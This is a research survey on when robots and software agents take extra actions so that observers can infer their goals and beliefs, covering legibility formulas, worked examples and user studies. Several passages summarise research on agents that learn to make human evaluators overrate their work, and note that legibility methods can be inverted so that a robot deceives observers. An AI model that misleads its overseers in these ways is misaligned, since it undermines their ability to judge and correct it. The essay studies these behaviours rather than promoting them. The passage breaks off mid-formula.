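# When agents should take extra actions only to make their knowledge legible to overseers

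## What it means for an agent to act in order to inform

Robots and software agents sometimes do more than a task requires so that a person can follow what they are doing. Suppose a robot arm and a person are clearing a table together, and two cups stand close to each other. The arm could reach straight for the left cup, but it swings wide to the left so that the person can tell almost from the start which cup it will take. The swing takes more time and energy and doesn't help the arm pick up the cup. Similarly, a software agent might install a package on a computer whose log records only errors. The log would look the same whether the installation succeeded or the agent skipped it, so the agent turns on detailed logging. This doesn't make the package run any better, but it lets the user see that the installation succeeded.

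Researchers have modeled both cases. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) studies an arm that bends away from a red object on its way to a green one, and recommends the bend. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the detailed logging and presents it as a failure. Whether extra effort to inform an observer is good design or a bad habit depends a lot on who is watching and what the agent stands to gain.

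An *observer* is a person or system that watches an agent and draws conclusions about it. An *informing action* is an action, or a change to an action that takes extra effort or resources, whose only benefit is what an observer learns from it. The definition includes changes because informing actions are often mixed with ordinary ones. Most of the arm's movement is plain reaching, and only the difference between the wide path and the direct path serves the observer. As a rough test, if the agent would do exactly the same with nobody watching and nobody ever going to read the log, it was not informing anyone. Dragan and Srinivasa make a similar point about handwriting, noting that people take care to write clearly for a reader but nobody expects the same care in a diary.

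People act to inform others all the time. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, give the example of a volleyball player who exaggerates her movements so that her teammates can tell a pass to the left from a pass to the right. On their theory, she weighs the extra muscular effort or awkward posture against the better chance that the play succeeds. In an earlier experiment of theirs, which they cite, only one of two partners knew the joint goal. The informed partner altered her movements, and stopped doing so once the other's uncertainty had dropped. That is fairly good evidence of purpose, since we would not expect a mere side effect of moving to stop then.

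Plenty of behaviour informs observers by accident. Vesper and Sevdalis (2020), in *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing*, distinguish information that is a by-product of acting from information that someone adds on purpose. For example, a straight reach for the only cup on the table fully reveals the goal and takes no extra effort, so nobody needs to justify it.

Other actions gather information for the agent itself, and cognitive scientists call these epistemic actions. *Emotions as pragmatic and epistemic actions* gives the standard example, from work by Kirsh and Maglio in 1994, of Tetris players who physically rotate a falling block to find out where it fits, rather than rotating it in their heads. In *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023) show how easily such an action also informs someone else. They filmed 16 people shaking a closed box to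 work out either how many objects it held or what shape the object inside was. A hundred other people watched the silent videos and correctly identified which of the two the players were trying to learn 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the box held the same contents in both rounds, new viewers were still right 64% of the time. The players revealed their goal to the viewers, but they shook the box to learn about its contents. Similarly, a software agent that runs a test because it needs the result is acting to inform itself, even if its user also reads the output.

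### Functional, predictable and legible behaviour

Dragan's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, sorts robot motion by what it does for an observer. *Functional* behaviour achieves the goal and avoids collisions. Most robot motion is functional, which is enough for a vacuum cleaner in an empty room. *Predictable* behaviour matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, which is usually the most efficient behaviour. *Legible* behaviour lets an observer infer the goal quickly and correctly while the action is still going on. More broadly, the term also covers behaviour that lets an observer infer what the agent believes.

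*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) argues that robotics papers were often mistaken to treat legibility as an effect of predictability. Predictability depends on inferring an action from a known goal, and legibility on inferring the goal from the action. For example, someone who knows that a friend wants coffee can predict that she will pour beans into the grinder, and someone who sees her pouring the beans can guess that she wants coffee. When only one goal is plausible, the same movement can be both predictable and legible. But if a robot reaches straight for one of two cups that sit side by side, the motion is what a person who knew the goal would expect, yet other observers can't tell which cup it wants until its hand has nearly arrived. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) says that a path that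 curves away early is less efficient but reveals the target sooner.

Conversely, a robot can make its target obvious and still alarm people on the way there by jittering or suddenly changing its plan, as *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out.

Terms are used less consistently once agents choose sequences of steps and not just paths through space. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, reserve "predictable" for behaviour that leaves few possible plans open, and use "explicable" for behaviour close to what the observer expected. Robotics papers mostly use "predictable" for both, although behaviour can be explicable without being predictable. If two equally short routes lead to a known goal, neither would surprise the observer, but the observer can't tell beforehand which one the agent will take.

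### Goals, beliefs and limits

Besides its goal, an agent can show an observer what it believes and the limits of its ability or confidence.

Beliefs matter most when the agent is working from a guess about the user. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, built an assistive arm that a person with a motor impairment steers with a joystick while the robot, which has no goal of its own, infers what the person wants and helps. Say the user wants a tissue, and a cup stands in nearly the same direction. If the arm helps along the shortest path, the user cannot tell whether it has understood, so they may keep steering when they don't need to, or discover a mistake late and have to drag the arm back. Liu and colleagues have the arm move in a way that fits "tissue" much better than "cup", so that the user can spot a wrong guess early.

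The same system also lets the user feel how confident the robot is from how firmly it helps. When its confidence is low, the robot leaves control with the user. It takes over more of the movement as its confidence rises and the hand nears the object.

An agent's limits of ability are harder to show through movement than its goals. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that takes a roundabout route because its protruding arm might hit a wall. The detour looks pointless to an observer who doesn't know about the arm, and moving more emphatically toward the goal would not explain it. An agent therefore needs an *observer model*, an assumption about how the observer forms beliefs from what it sees, and this model can be wrong about much more than goals. Chakraborti and colleagues note that an observer may also misjudge the agent's beliefs, capabilities and rewards, and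 may have limited powers of reasoning. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* concludes that when movement cannot settle an ambiguity, the robot should give way or ask.

### Bystanders, collaborators and overseers

Observers differ in what they need and what power they have. A bystander mostly needs to stay out of the way, which can be harder than it sounds. *Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju, 2011) reports that robots tend to stand still while they compute a movement and then start abruptly, and that even robotics researchers have mistaken a computing robot for an idle one and narrowly escaped a swinging arm. A collaborator needs more information, and needs it sooner, because she has to choose a suitable action of her own and time it.

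Neither of them decides how well the agent scores. The arm's interests align reasonably well with its partner's. If the arm misleads its partner about which cup it will take, the table takes longer to clear, which is a worse result for an arm whose objective is a clear table.

An *overseer* is an observer who can correct, stop, approve or reward the agent. This is a role, so one person can be both collaborator and overseer, like a programmer who works alongside a coding agent and also decides whether to accept its changes. Rewarding the agent, unlike the other roles, makes the observer's opinion part of what the agent is optimising.

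Lang and colleagues study this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare pairs of an agent's attempts and the agent learns to produce the kind they prefer. People can judge only what they see, such as a log file, so training pushes the agent towards whatever looks best in the log. Unless the log shows everything that matters, the agent gains by correcting an evaluator who underrates its work and loses by correcting one who overrates it. Lang and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that if such training steers an agent away from the best behaviour, the agent is making the evaluator overrate it more, sacrificing real value to avoid being underrated, or both. Detailed logging that takes more effort than it is worth is an example of the second, and it leaves the overseer worse off even if everything in the log is true.

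Skill at informing does not protect against deception either. Dragan's thesis reverses the method that makes a robot's goal clear, so that the arm moves in whatever way makes a wrong guess about its goal most likely. Footballers do the same when they feint. An agent that can predict what an observer will conclude can use the prediction to inform or to deceive, depending on what the task or the training rewards.

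### Where the idea came from

Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, describe a strong and early human inclination to treat behaviour as directed at a goal. They identify two inferences, from action to goal and from goal to action, on which Dragan and her colleagues later built their work on legible motion. Both inferences rely on the expectation that others will take an efficient route to what they want. In experiments, even infants have shown surprise at an agent that takes a needlessly long one.

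Research on joint action also studied the sender. In typical experiments one participant, the leader, knows the target and the other, the follower, does not. *Joint Action*, a review of this work, describes leaders who lift their hands higher than necessary so that followers can recognise where they are heading. Vesper and Sevdalis mention duet pianists who raised their fingers higher when the experimenters restricted what they could hear of each other.

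People also recognise some movements as messages because the movements achieve nothing else. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed people the path of a walking figure and asked how likely it was that the figure was communicating. Odd and repetitive paths scored high. When the experimenters drew in obstacles that gave the same paths a practical explanation, the average rating fell from 4.6 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. A wave of the hand is recognised as a message in this way, whereas an observer reads the arm's wide swing as a reach and need never notice that it was for her benefit.

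Animators had known for decades how to prepare an audience for an action. In 1981, Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston set down the Disney studio's principles, including anticipation, a small preparatory movement that signals the action to come. John Lasseter of Pixar brought the principles to computer animation in 1987. Takayama and colleagues, one of them a Pixar animator, later applied them to an animated version of a real robot, the PR2. They showed 273 people online clips of it opening a door, delivering a drink, ushering someone into a room and asking for help plugging itself in. In some versions the robot showed forethought, for instance by looking over the door handle first.

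Viewers who saw the robot show forethought felt surer of what it was trying to do (5.7 against 5.2 on a seven-point scale) and found it more appealing, but their descriptions of its intention were not measurably more accurate. The scoring was crude, since it looked for keywords such as "open" or "plug", and Takayama and colleagues suspect that the scenes made the intention too easy to guess, because a door in an otherwise empty picture is a strong hint. Even so, greater confidence without greater accuracy is an awkward early result for the idea of acting in order to inform. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a review of 27 articles, is more favourable and concludes that such techniques help people understand what a robot intends.

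The 2013 paper by Dragan and colleagues added a formal model of the observer, which a robot could use to compute the helpful movement itself. The optimisation produced exaggeration, an old Disney animation principle, although no one had programmed it in.

### Three views and what divides them

Dragan argues that an agent should shape the action itself for the observer whenever its goal would otherwise be ambiguous. Liu and colleagues extend this to the agent's beliefs and add the practical argument that a display needs extra hardware and divides the user's attention, whereas the user is already watching the robot's arm.

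Another view is that the agent should act efficiently and put the information in a *separate signal*, which is a message, light, sound or report that leaves the task unchanged. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026), the robot announces an upcoming action with explicit messages, and "legibility" means how correctly people interpret them. People still have to understand the signal, but they don't have to infer the robot's intent from the curve of its movement.

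The remaining view, which draws on Lang and colleagues, is suspicious of both movements and reports as ways for an agent to show what it knows. If an overseer's approval shapes them, the agent learns to make a good impression, which is valuable only to the extent that it matches the facts.

The disagreement depends on four questions, each at least partly open to evidence. Does informing behaviour help observers, or does it mainly make them feel better informed? How much time and effort does it take, how much does it reduce the quality of the agent's work, and when does the observer's gain justify this? Can developers train an agent to report honestly when they can reward only the reports they find convincing? When an agent built on a language model writes out its reasoning and keeps a record of its work, does that text match what the agent knows?

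## The case for moving so that an observer can infer the goal

A person who shares a table with a robot watches its arm and guesses what it will do next, even if no one designed the movement to be read. Dragan and colleagues concluded in 2013 that robots therefore have to plan their motion differently. Dragan and Srinivasa describe earlier attempts to make motion easier to read. Some roboticists had robots learn from demonstrations so that the motion would match what people expect. Others kept the arm where the person could see it, or programmed in animators' devices such as anticipation. None of these methods had the robot calculate how likely the observer was to guess right. Dragan and colleagues wanted the robot to choose, out of all the paths to its goal, the one that gives an observer the best chance of guessing the goal correctly and early. To do that, the robot needs a formula that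 predicts what the observer will guess.

### How the observer guesses

The formula quantifies people's expectation that others will move efficiently. A cost function, $C$, measures how inefficient a path is, in the simplest case by its length. In this model, the observer considers a path exponentially less likely as its cost rises, so she treats wasteful paths as unlikely but still possible.

Suppose the robot started at $S$ and has reached $Q$. For each possible goal $G$, the observer adds the cost of the path so far to the cost of the cheapest way to finish, and compares the total with the cheapest route from the start:

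$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(G)\,\exp\Big(-\big[\,C(S \to Q) + V_G(Q) - V_G(S)\,\big]\Big)$$

Here $V_G(Q)$ is the least effort needed to get from $Q$ to $G$, and $V_G(S)$ is the least effort needed to get there from the start. $P(G)$ is the probability the observer gave $G$ before the robot moved, and $Z$ makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The term in square brackets is the effort the robot would have wasted if it were heading for $G$. The observer's best guess is the goal for which the robot would have wasted the least effort, unless she already had a strong reason to expect another.

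Dragan and Srinivasa derive this from Bayes' rule. They model the probability of seeing a movement, given a goal, as the share of all paths to that goal that begin with that movement, giving more weight to more efficient paths. Every possible path is hard to add up, so they approximate the total using only the most efficient one.

A path is legible if the observer gives the true goal, $G^*$, a high probability early on. The legibility score is the average of that probability along the path, with more weight on the early moments:

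$$\text{Legibility} = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \text{path up to } t)\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt}$$

$T$ is the duration of the movement. The weight $T-t$ falls to zero by the end, when the hand has reached the object and the goal is already obvious. Researchers still use the score. For example, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses it with path length as the cost.

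### A worked example

A robot's hand starts at (0,0), and two cups stand at (-2,10) and (2,10), each 10.2 units away. Shorter paths count as more efficient. The robot is going to pick up the right-hand cup, but before the hand moves, the observer considers both cups equally likely targets.

If the hand goes straight to the right-hand cup, it passes (1,5) halfway. From there the right-hand cup is 5.1 units away and the left-hand cup 5.8. The hand has travelled no extra distance if it is heading right, and 0.73 extra units if it is heading left. The observer therefore gives the right-hand cup a probability of 1/(1 + e^-0.73), or 0.68, so she is still far from sure halfway through the movement.

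If the hand instead passes through (3,5), the right-hand cup is again 5.1 units away, but the left-hand one is now 7.1. The detour adds 0.73 units to the straight path to the right-hand cup and 2.70 to the straight path to the left-hand one. The difference of 1.97 gives the right-hand cup a probability of 0.88. The whole path to that cup is 10.9 units long, about 7% longer than the straight one.

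The observer also learns more from the bent path early in the movement. A fifth of the way along, she gives the right-hand cup a probability of 0.55 on the straight path and 0.63 on the bent one. At constant speed, the legibility score over the whole movement is about 0.62 for the straight path and about 0.72 for the bent one.

### Why the most predictable path is often not the most legible

Bayes' rule also shows how legible motion differs from predictable motion:

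$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{motion}) = \frac{P(\text{motion} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})}{P(\text{motion})}$$

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) describes predictable motion as maximising P(motion | goal) and legible motion as maximising P(goal | motion). Bayes' rule calculates P(goal | motion) by dividing the joint probability of the motion and the goal by the total probability of the motion across every goal the robot might have. A robot can therefore make its true goal easier to infer by moving in a way that is less likely for that goal, as long as the motion becomes proportionally less likely still for the other goals.

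The bend in the example does this by making the movement about half as likely for a robot heading to the right-hand cup, but about one-seventh as likely for a robot heading to the left-hand cup.

Predictable and legible motion are the same when an efficient path to the true goal would be a very inefficient path to any other goal. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a corridor with a possible destination at each end. A robot that drives towards one end already shows that it isn't going to the other, so it has no reason to exaggerate its motion.

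The direct reach is also the most legible movement when the target stands between two other objects because, as Dragan and Srinivasa note, any swing to the side suggests one of the outer objects. It may still not be very legible. If the worked example had a third cup at (0,10), an observer who saw the hand halfway along the straight line to that cup would give it a probability of only 0.38, barely above the 0.33 of a random guess.

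In general, the closer together the candidate objects are, the further the robot has to depart from the expected path to tell them apart.

### How much exaggeration is too much

To find a legible path, the robot starts from the most predictable one and repeatedly adjusts the whole path in the direction that raises the score. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, discovered that with two goals this process need never settle. Each adjustment pushes the path further from the wrong goal and raises the score a little more, so the path can become arbitrarily strange. The same thing happens if we keep moving the bend in the worked example further out:

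| The path passes through | Probability of the right-hand cup at that point | Total length | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,5), the straight path | 0.68 | 10.2 | none |
| (3,5) | 0.88 | 10.9 | 7% |
| (6,5) | 0.95 | 14.2 | 39% |
| (10,5) | 0.97 | 20.6 | 102% |

The small detour provides most of the clarity, and going further takes the robot more and more effort for smaller and smaller gains. The score doesn't limit the detour, because the penalty for the path so far is the same for both cups and cancels out. However extreme the detour, the observer in this model considers only which cup it fits better.

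A real person who sees an arm swing far out over the edge of the table may instead conclude that the robot is broken, or that it is reaching for something not on the list. The formula gives these possibilities no probability, since it divides all of it among the listed goals. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore let the robot maximise legibility only among paths whose cost satisfies $C \le \beta$. They call this range a *trust region*, because they trust their model of the observer within it. In the worked example, a cap of 11 would allow the path through (3,5) and forbid the one through (6,5).

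Dragan and Srinivasa then tested whether people stop benefiting from more exaggeration at some point. They recruited 320 people online and kept the answers of 297, after removing incomplete answers and those from people who failed an attention check. Each person watched one slow, 28-second video of a dot moving towards one of two goals, and stopped it as soon as they felt confident which goal it was. Correct guesses scored more the earlier they came, and wrong guesses scored nothing. The study compared seven levels of exaggeration: the straight path ($\beta$ at its minimum) and caps of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320.

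Every path with a cap of 20 or more did significantly better than the straight one. The average score was highest at a cap of 40, and the amount of exaggeration explained about a fifth of the variation in people's scores, a fairly large effect for a study of this kind. Dragan and Srinivasa had predicted that scores would fall beyond 40, but they didn't fall significantly.

The distribution of answers suggested why. With the most exaggerated path, people either guessed almost at once or waited until the dot had nearly arrived, so the score contained little information about what they thought in between. In a follow-up with 90 people, Dragan and Srinivasa showed only the first half of the movement and asked people to guess the goal, rate their confidence and say how strongly they believed the dot was heading for neither goal. Confidence, with wrong guesses counted against it, was higher with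 a cap of 40 than with the straight path or a cap of 320. People who saw the most exaggerated path were also much more inclined to think the dot was going somewhere else.

The evidence that some exaggeration helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that a lot of it hurts, because the harm appeared only in a follow-up designed after the main study failed to find it. Both studies also used a dot on a flat surface with two goals, so we can't use the number 40 to set the cap for a real arm. Dragan and Srinivasa say that finding the right cap is an open problem, and suggest learning it from users or basing it on how ambiguous the scene is.

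Newer methods, which learn to generate motion from examples, have the same problem. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises a leading one, Legibility Diffuser, because it ignores how ambiguous the scene is and someone has to tune the strength of the effect by hand. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* provides a setting that ranges from -1 for the most ambiguous movement, through 0 for the predictable one, to 1 for the most legible, but the robot's designer still has to choose the value.

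That decision affects more than the length of the path. If it helps an observer tell the two goals apart, Dragan and Srinivasa's optimiser moves the arm much closer to an obstacle than the observer would expect. Someone who cares about the obstacle would want a firmer limit than a cap on total cost.

### From movements to plans

Software agents carry out a sequence of discrete actions rather than a continuous movement, and so do robots at the level of "fetch the box, then open the door". Persiani and Hellström (2026) apply the idea of legible movement to such plans in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, using standard planning programs.

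Their observer compares two plans for each possible goal. One is the cheapest plan that achieves the goal, and the other is the cheapest plan that achieves it and also includes the actions the observer has already seen. The ratio of the two costs measures how sensible the observed actions are if that is the goal:

$$R = \frac{\text{cost of the cheapest plan}}{\text{cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions}}$$

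A ratio of 1 means that the agent has wasted nothing. The observer considers a goal less likely when its ratio $R$ is lower, because she takes the probability of the observed actions given that goal to be proportional to $e^{R/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets how sharply she distinguishes between goals.

Suppose a software agent might be either upgrading a database or moving it to another server. The shortest upgrade takes 10 steps and the shortest move takes 8. The agent's first two steps belong to the shortest upgrade, so the ratio for upgrading is 1. A move that included those two steps would take 10 steps in all, so its ratio is 0.8. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and both goals were equally likely beforehand, the observer now gives the upgrade a probability of 0.88. An agent that can do its steps in any order could do the revealing ones first and inform her without taking any extra steps.

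To find a legible plan, Persiani and Hellström generate up to 200 different plans for the true goal. They score each by averaging its legibility after every step and subtracting a penalty for length, then keep the best. The penalty serves a similar purpose to the trust region, but it lowers a plan's score for extra steps instead of capping them.

They tested this on nine standard planning problems, each with four candidate goals and a simulated observer. The extra plan length needed for legibility depended heavily on the problem. On a campus problem, the most legible plan scored 32% higher on legibility than the shortest plan and was 10% longer. On a parcel delivery problem, legibility and plan length both tripled. Stacking blocks had the worst trade-off, with legibility rising to 2.4 times its original value while the plan became more than six times as long. In an intrusion problem, legibility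 could not be improved when the observer saw every action.

Some of the very long plans contained loops, in which the agent repeats actions that keep pointing to its goal. An overseer would probably find these loops as strange as an arm that swings out further and further. A small penalty cut the delivery plan to 17% longer than the shortest one, while legibility was still 43% higher. A penalty ten times larger removed almost all of the extra length and the benefit. Persiani and Hellström leave it to future work to test whether people agree with the simulated observer.

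The approach also works for agents that have no particular end point. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes experiments in which each agent learned by trial and error to get through a tunnel while walking on cells of one colour as much as possible. The researchers then added a bonus that made actions more attractive to the agent the more clearly they distinguished its habits from those of agents trained on other colours. The agent began to avoid the other colours. A moderate bonus raised legibility to 1.6 times its original level, but the agent's rate of getting through the tunnel without hitting anything fell from 99% to 95%. A bonus five times larger raised legibility only to 1.7 times its original level, and the success rate fell to 87%.

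Rewarding an agent for being legible can also make it less likely to reach its goal. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) studies agents whose observer sees only part of what they do. In one of its grid problems, the rewards became small once the observer strongly believed in the correct goal, and the planning algorithm then had trouble finding a plan that was sure to reach it, so the researchers had to combine the legibility reward with another one.

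### What if the observer model is wrong?

All of this depends on the robot correctly predicting how the observer will interpret its movements. If the prediction is wrong, the robot takes a detour that doesn't help the observer or that suggests the wrong object.

Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they expected a two-armed robot called HERB to reach for a bottle, and each described a different movement for a different reason. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time. If every observer has her own idea of what is efficient for a robot, no single cost function can be right for all of them.

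One reply is to correct the model where we know it is wrong. The original formula assumes that the observer sees everything, as if from directly above. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, project the path and the goals onto what the observer sees and compute the costs there. For someone watching from the side, a swing to the right is barely visible, but the further of two bottles appears higher up, so the arm swings upwards to show that it is reaching for that one.

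The same method works when something blocks part of the observer's view. Exaggerating the hand's motion is pointless while the hand is hidden, so the robot moves it directly there and exaggerates only where the observer can see. In a test with 94 usable answers, people inferred the goal significantly better from a path planned for the blocked view than from one planned for an all-seeing observer, even though the two had the same path cost and duration.

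In a study by Nikolaidis and colleagues, which used a simulated arm and collected 278 answers, people guessed the goal correctly 44% of the time when the robot had planned for their viewpoint, against 20% when it had planned for an all-seeing observer. Even 44% may be worse than chance, because the paper's pictures show two bottles, and if people were choosing between two, random guesses would have been right 50% of the time. Nikolaidis and colleagues accept that from some viewpoints moving the arm differently may not be enough, and suggest using the head and torso as well. They didn't test a plain direct reach, so we can't tell whether exaggerating for the wrong viewpoint was worse than not exaggerating at all. In an earlier study of pointing gestures, *Legible Robot Pointing* (Holladay, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), how much legible pointing helped varied with the viewpoint, but it never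 made the gesture less clear.

Observers may also be distracted. Goyal and colleagues account for this by dividing all the costs in the formula by a number, $\lambda$, that grows as the observer pays less attention. In the worked example, a fully attentive observer ($\lambda = 1$) assigns the right-hand cup a probability of 0.68 on the straight path and 0.88 on the bent one. With $\lambda$ at 2, these fall to 0.59 and 0.73. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the observer's probabilities for all the goals approach equality, however the agent moves.

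A more basic mistake is to inform the observer about the wrong thing. Someone who meets a robot in a hallway needs to know which side it will pass her on more than where it will end up. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway while a robot came the other way. People moved more smoothly when the robot made its passing side clear than when it made its destination clear, especially if it updated the side as they moved. They also found the robot more competent and the encounter less demanding. The robot used the same formula in both cases, and only the list of things the observer might be wondering about changed.

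The robot may also know things about the task that the observer doesn't. Persiani and Hellström imagine a scout robot searching a building full of toxic gas while a commander outside follows it on a map. The map shows the rooms but not the obstacles the robot has detected, so a sensible detour could look to the commander like a trip to a different room. The robot therefore uses the commander's map to judge how clearly a route shows its destination, and its own map to judge how difficult the route is. It may cross some difficult ground to keep its destination clear. This works only if the robot is right about what is on the commander's map, and Persiani and Hellström concede that an agent can't in general know what model its observer is using. In *The Mirror Agent Model* they instead assume that the observer thinks the way the agent does, though possibly with different beliefs.

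The robot could learn from people instead of guessing. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest having observers demonstrate the movements they expect, and also letting people get used to how the robot moves. Their early results suggest that familiarity helps when the motion is already fairly natural but has severe limits when it isn't. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) proposes a more direct method. Researchers who test legible motion already show people a path and ask them to guess the goal, so a neural network could learn from those guesses which movements suggest which goals. The network worked in scenes it hadn't seen before, including ones with a different number of objects. However, Wallkötter and colleagues trained and tested it on scores computed by existing formulas, including Dragan's, and not on people's guesses. The network can evidently learn to imitate researchers'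 models of the observer, but whether it can learn a better model from real observers is still unknown.

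## The case for showing what the agent has learned and what it still doubts

Someone who supervises a robot arm needs to know more than where it is heading. Suppose she is steering the arm to put a coffee cup on the lower of two shelves. If the arm has already inferred this goal, she can let go of the joystick. If it is still uncertain, she should stay nearby and guide it when it reaches the shelves. If it has inferred the upper shelf, she should correct it now. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, use a similar example to distinguish a robot's intent from its inference. The intent is what the robot is about to do. The inference also includes the alternatives it still considers likely and how sure it is.

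An overseer's choice between correcting the agent, waiting and handing over control depends mostly on what the agent has inferred. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. The teacher can narrow the gap by repeatedly running the robot and watching it, but in the worst case she finds out what it learned only after it has been at work for some time.

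### Questions that teach the robot and mislead the person

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) studies a robot that learns by asking questions. The robot shows a person two ways of doing a task, she picks the one she prefers, and the robot updates its estimate of what she wants. The robot would ask questions anyway, so the informing action here is asking a different question than it otherwise would.

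Their example is a robot arm that puts away dishes. The user wants it to stack them and to carry them close to the table so that they won't break if they fall. Her earlier answers have made the robot sure that she wants the dishes stacked, but not how high she wants them carried. The question that would teach it most asks her to choose between a low path that stacks the dishes and a path that stays high throughout and therefore doesn't stack them. Her answer would give the robot clear evidence about the height. But she has just seen it offer to leave the dishes unstacked, so she concludes that it hasn't understood the stacking either.

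The robot could instead show two paths that both stack the dishes and both go up and down on the way. She would then see what it knows and what it doubts, but the robot would learn nothing from her choice because both paths have the same average height. As a compromise, it could pair a path that stays low with one that starts high and comes down to stack the dishes.

Habibian and colleagues find such compromises automatically by tracking the robot's belief about how much the person cares about each feature of the task, such as height, and the person's belief about what the robot has learned. They describe what the robot has learned, $z$, with two numbers for each feature: the average value the feature would have if the robot acted on its current knowledge, and how much that value would vary. In the example, the stacking distance might have an average of 0 and a spread of 0, and the height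 an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3.

The person can't see $z$, so she infers it from the questions. The model assumes that she expects a robot to vary what it is unsure about and keep the rest the same:

$$P(Q \mid z) \propto \exp\big(-\lVert (\mu_Q, \sigma_Q) - z \rVert^2\big)$$

Here $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the averages and spreads of the features across the paths in question $Q$. Suppose she is wondering whether the robot has mastered stacking (average 0, spread 0) or has no idea about it (average 0.5, spread 0.5). The robot shows her one path that stacks the dishes and one that leaves them a full unit apart. The average and spread for this question are both 0.5, so it matches "no idea" exactly and is a squared distance of 0.5 from "mastered". If she started undecided, and the formula's scaling is the same for both possibilities, she now gives "no idea" a probability of 62%. After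 three such questions she gives it 82%, even if the robot already knew how to stack before the first one.

The robot then chooses the question with the highest total of two terms:

$$I(\theta;\, \text{answer} \mid Q) + \lambda\, b_H(z^*)$$

The first term is how much the robot expects to learn about her preferences, $\theta$, from the answer. The second is the probability she would assign to what the robot has actually learned, $z^*$, after seeing the question. The designer chooses $\lambda$, the weight on the second term. When $\lambda$ is zero, the robot chooses questions only to learn, and when it is very high, only to be understood.

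The balance also shifts over time, because every answer leaves the robot with less to learn. Habibian and colleagues prove that if the person's preferences stay fixed and her answers are consistent with them, the first term shrinks to zero and the robot eventually chooses questions only for what they reveal to her. The robot therefore does most of its informing when this sacrifices little learning, which is also roughly when she has to decide whether it can work alone. But if she changes her mind late in the process, the robot will be asking the kind of question least likely to detect the change.

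In simulations with a robot arm and a self-driving car, 100 simulated people each answered 20 questions. They learned no more about what the robot knew from purely informative questions than from random ones, and the robot learned about as slowly from purely revealing questions as from random ones. Mixed questions did well on both counts. The simulated people needed to remember only the last three questions, though remembering just one was not enough. However, they interpreted the questions with the same formula that the robot used to choose them. The simulations therefore show that the two aims are compatible if the formula correctly describes how people interpret questions, which had to be tested with real people.

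In an online survey, fifty people watched sets of three questions in which a robot arm moved across a table. They rated how well the robot understood preferences about its height, its distance from a ball, and whether it should finish above a bowl. In half the sets the robot was unsure only about height, and in the other half it was unsure about both height and distance from the ball. In both cases, people rated it as significantly less sure about the preferences it was in fact unsure about. All of the questions were chosen only to reveal what the robot had learned and what it still doubted, so the survey supports the formula but doesn't show that informative questions mislead people.

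The evidence for that comes from two small studies with a real robot arm. In one, ten people taught the robot three tasks by answering eight questions each time, once with informative questions and once with mixed ones. They found the mixed questions easier, more revealing and better focused on what the robot didn't know. They saw no significant difference in how well the robot had learned, although with ten people a modest loss could easily go unnoticed.

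The other study, with ten new people, is more useful because it asked for an overseer's judgements. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, one of three preferences it was supposed to learn. After twelve informative questions, people were unsure whether it had learned any of the three, including the two it had learned. After twelve mixed questions, they correctly identified the cup as the preference it hadn't learned. In a stacking task, people could stop teaching as soon as they thought the robot was ready, which it typically was after two to four questions. With the informative robot, they answered all twelve questions allowed and never decided to let it work alone. With the mixed robot, which learned as much or nearly as much, they stopped after about six.

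In both tasks the robot was either right or unsure. If it were sure of something false, such as the wrong place to stack the dishes, a revealing question would show two paths that share the mistake. The person would probably notice, but she can answer only "the first", "the second" or "I don't know". None of these answers lets her point out the mistake, so the robot would also need to give her a way to correct it.

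### An arm that shows which goal it has inferred

The assistive arm of Liu and colleagues has less time to make itself understood. Its user may push the joystick at any moment, so it can't plan a whole legible path in advance. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the legibility score for paths with a measure for a single step:

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \log \pi(a \mid \theta^*) - \log \max_{\theta \neq \theta^*} \pi(a \mid \theta)$$

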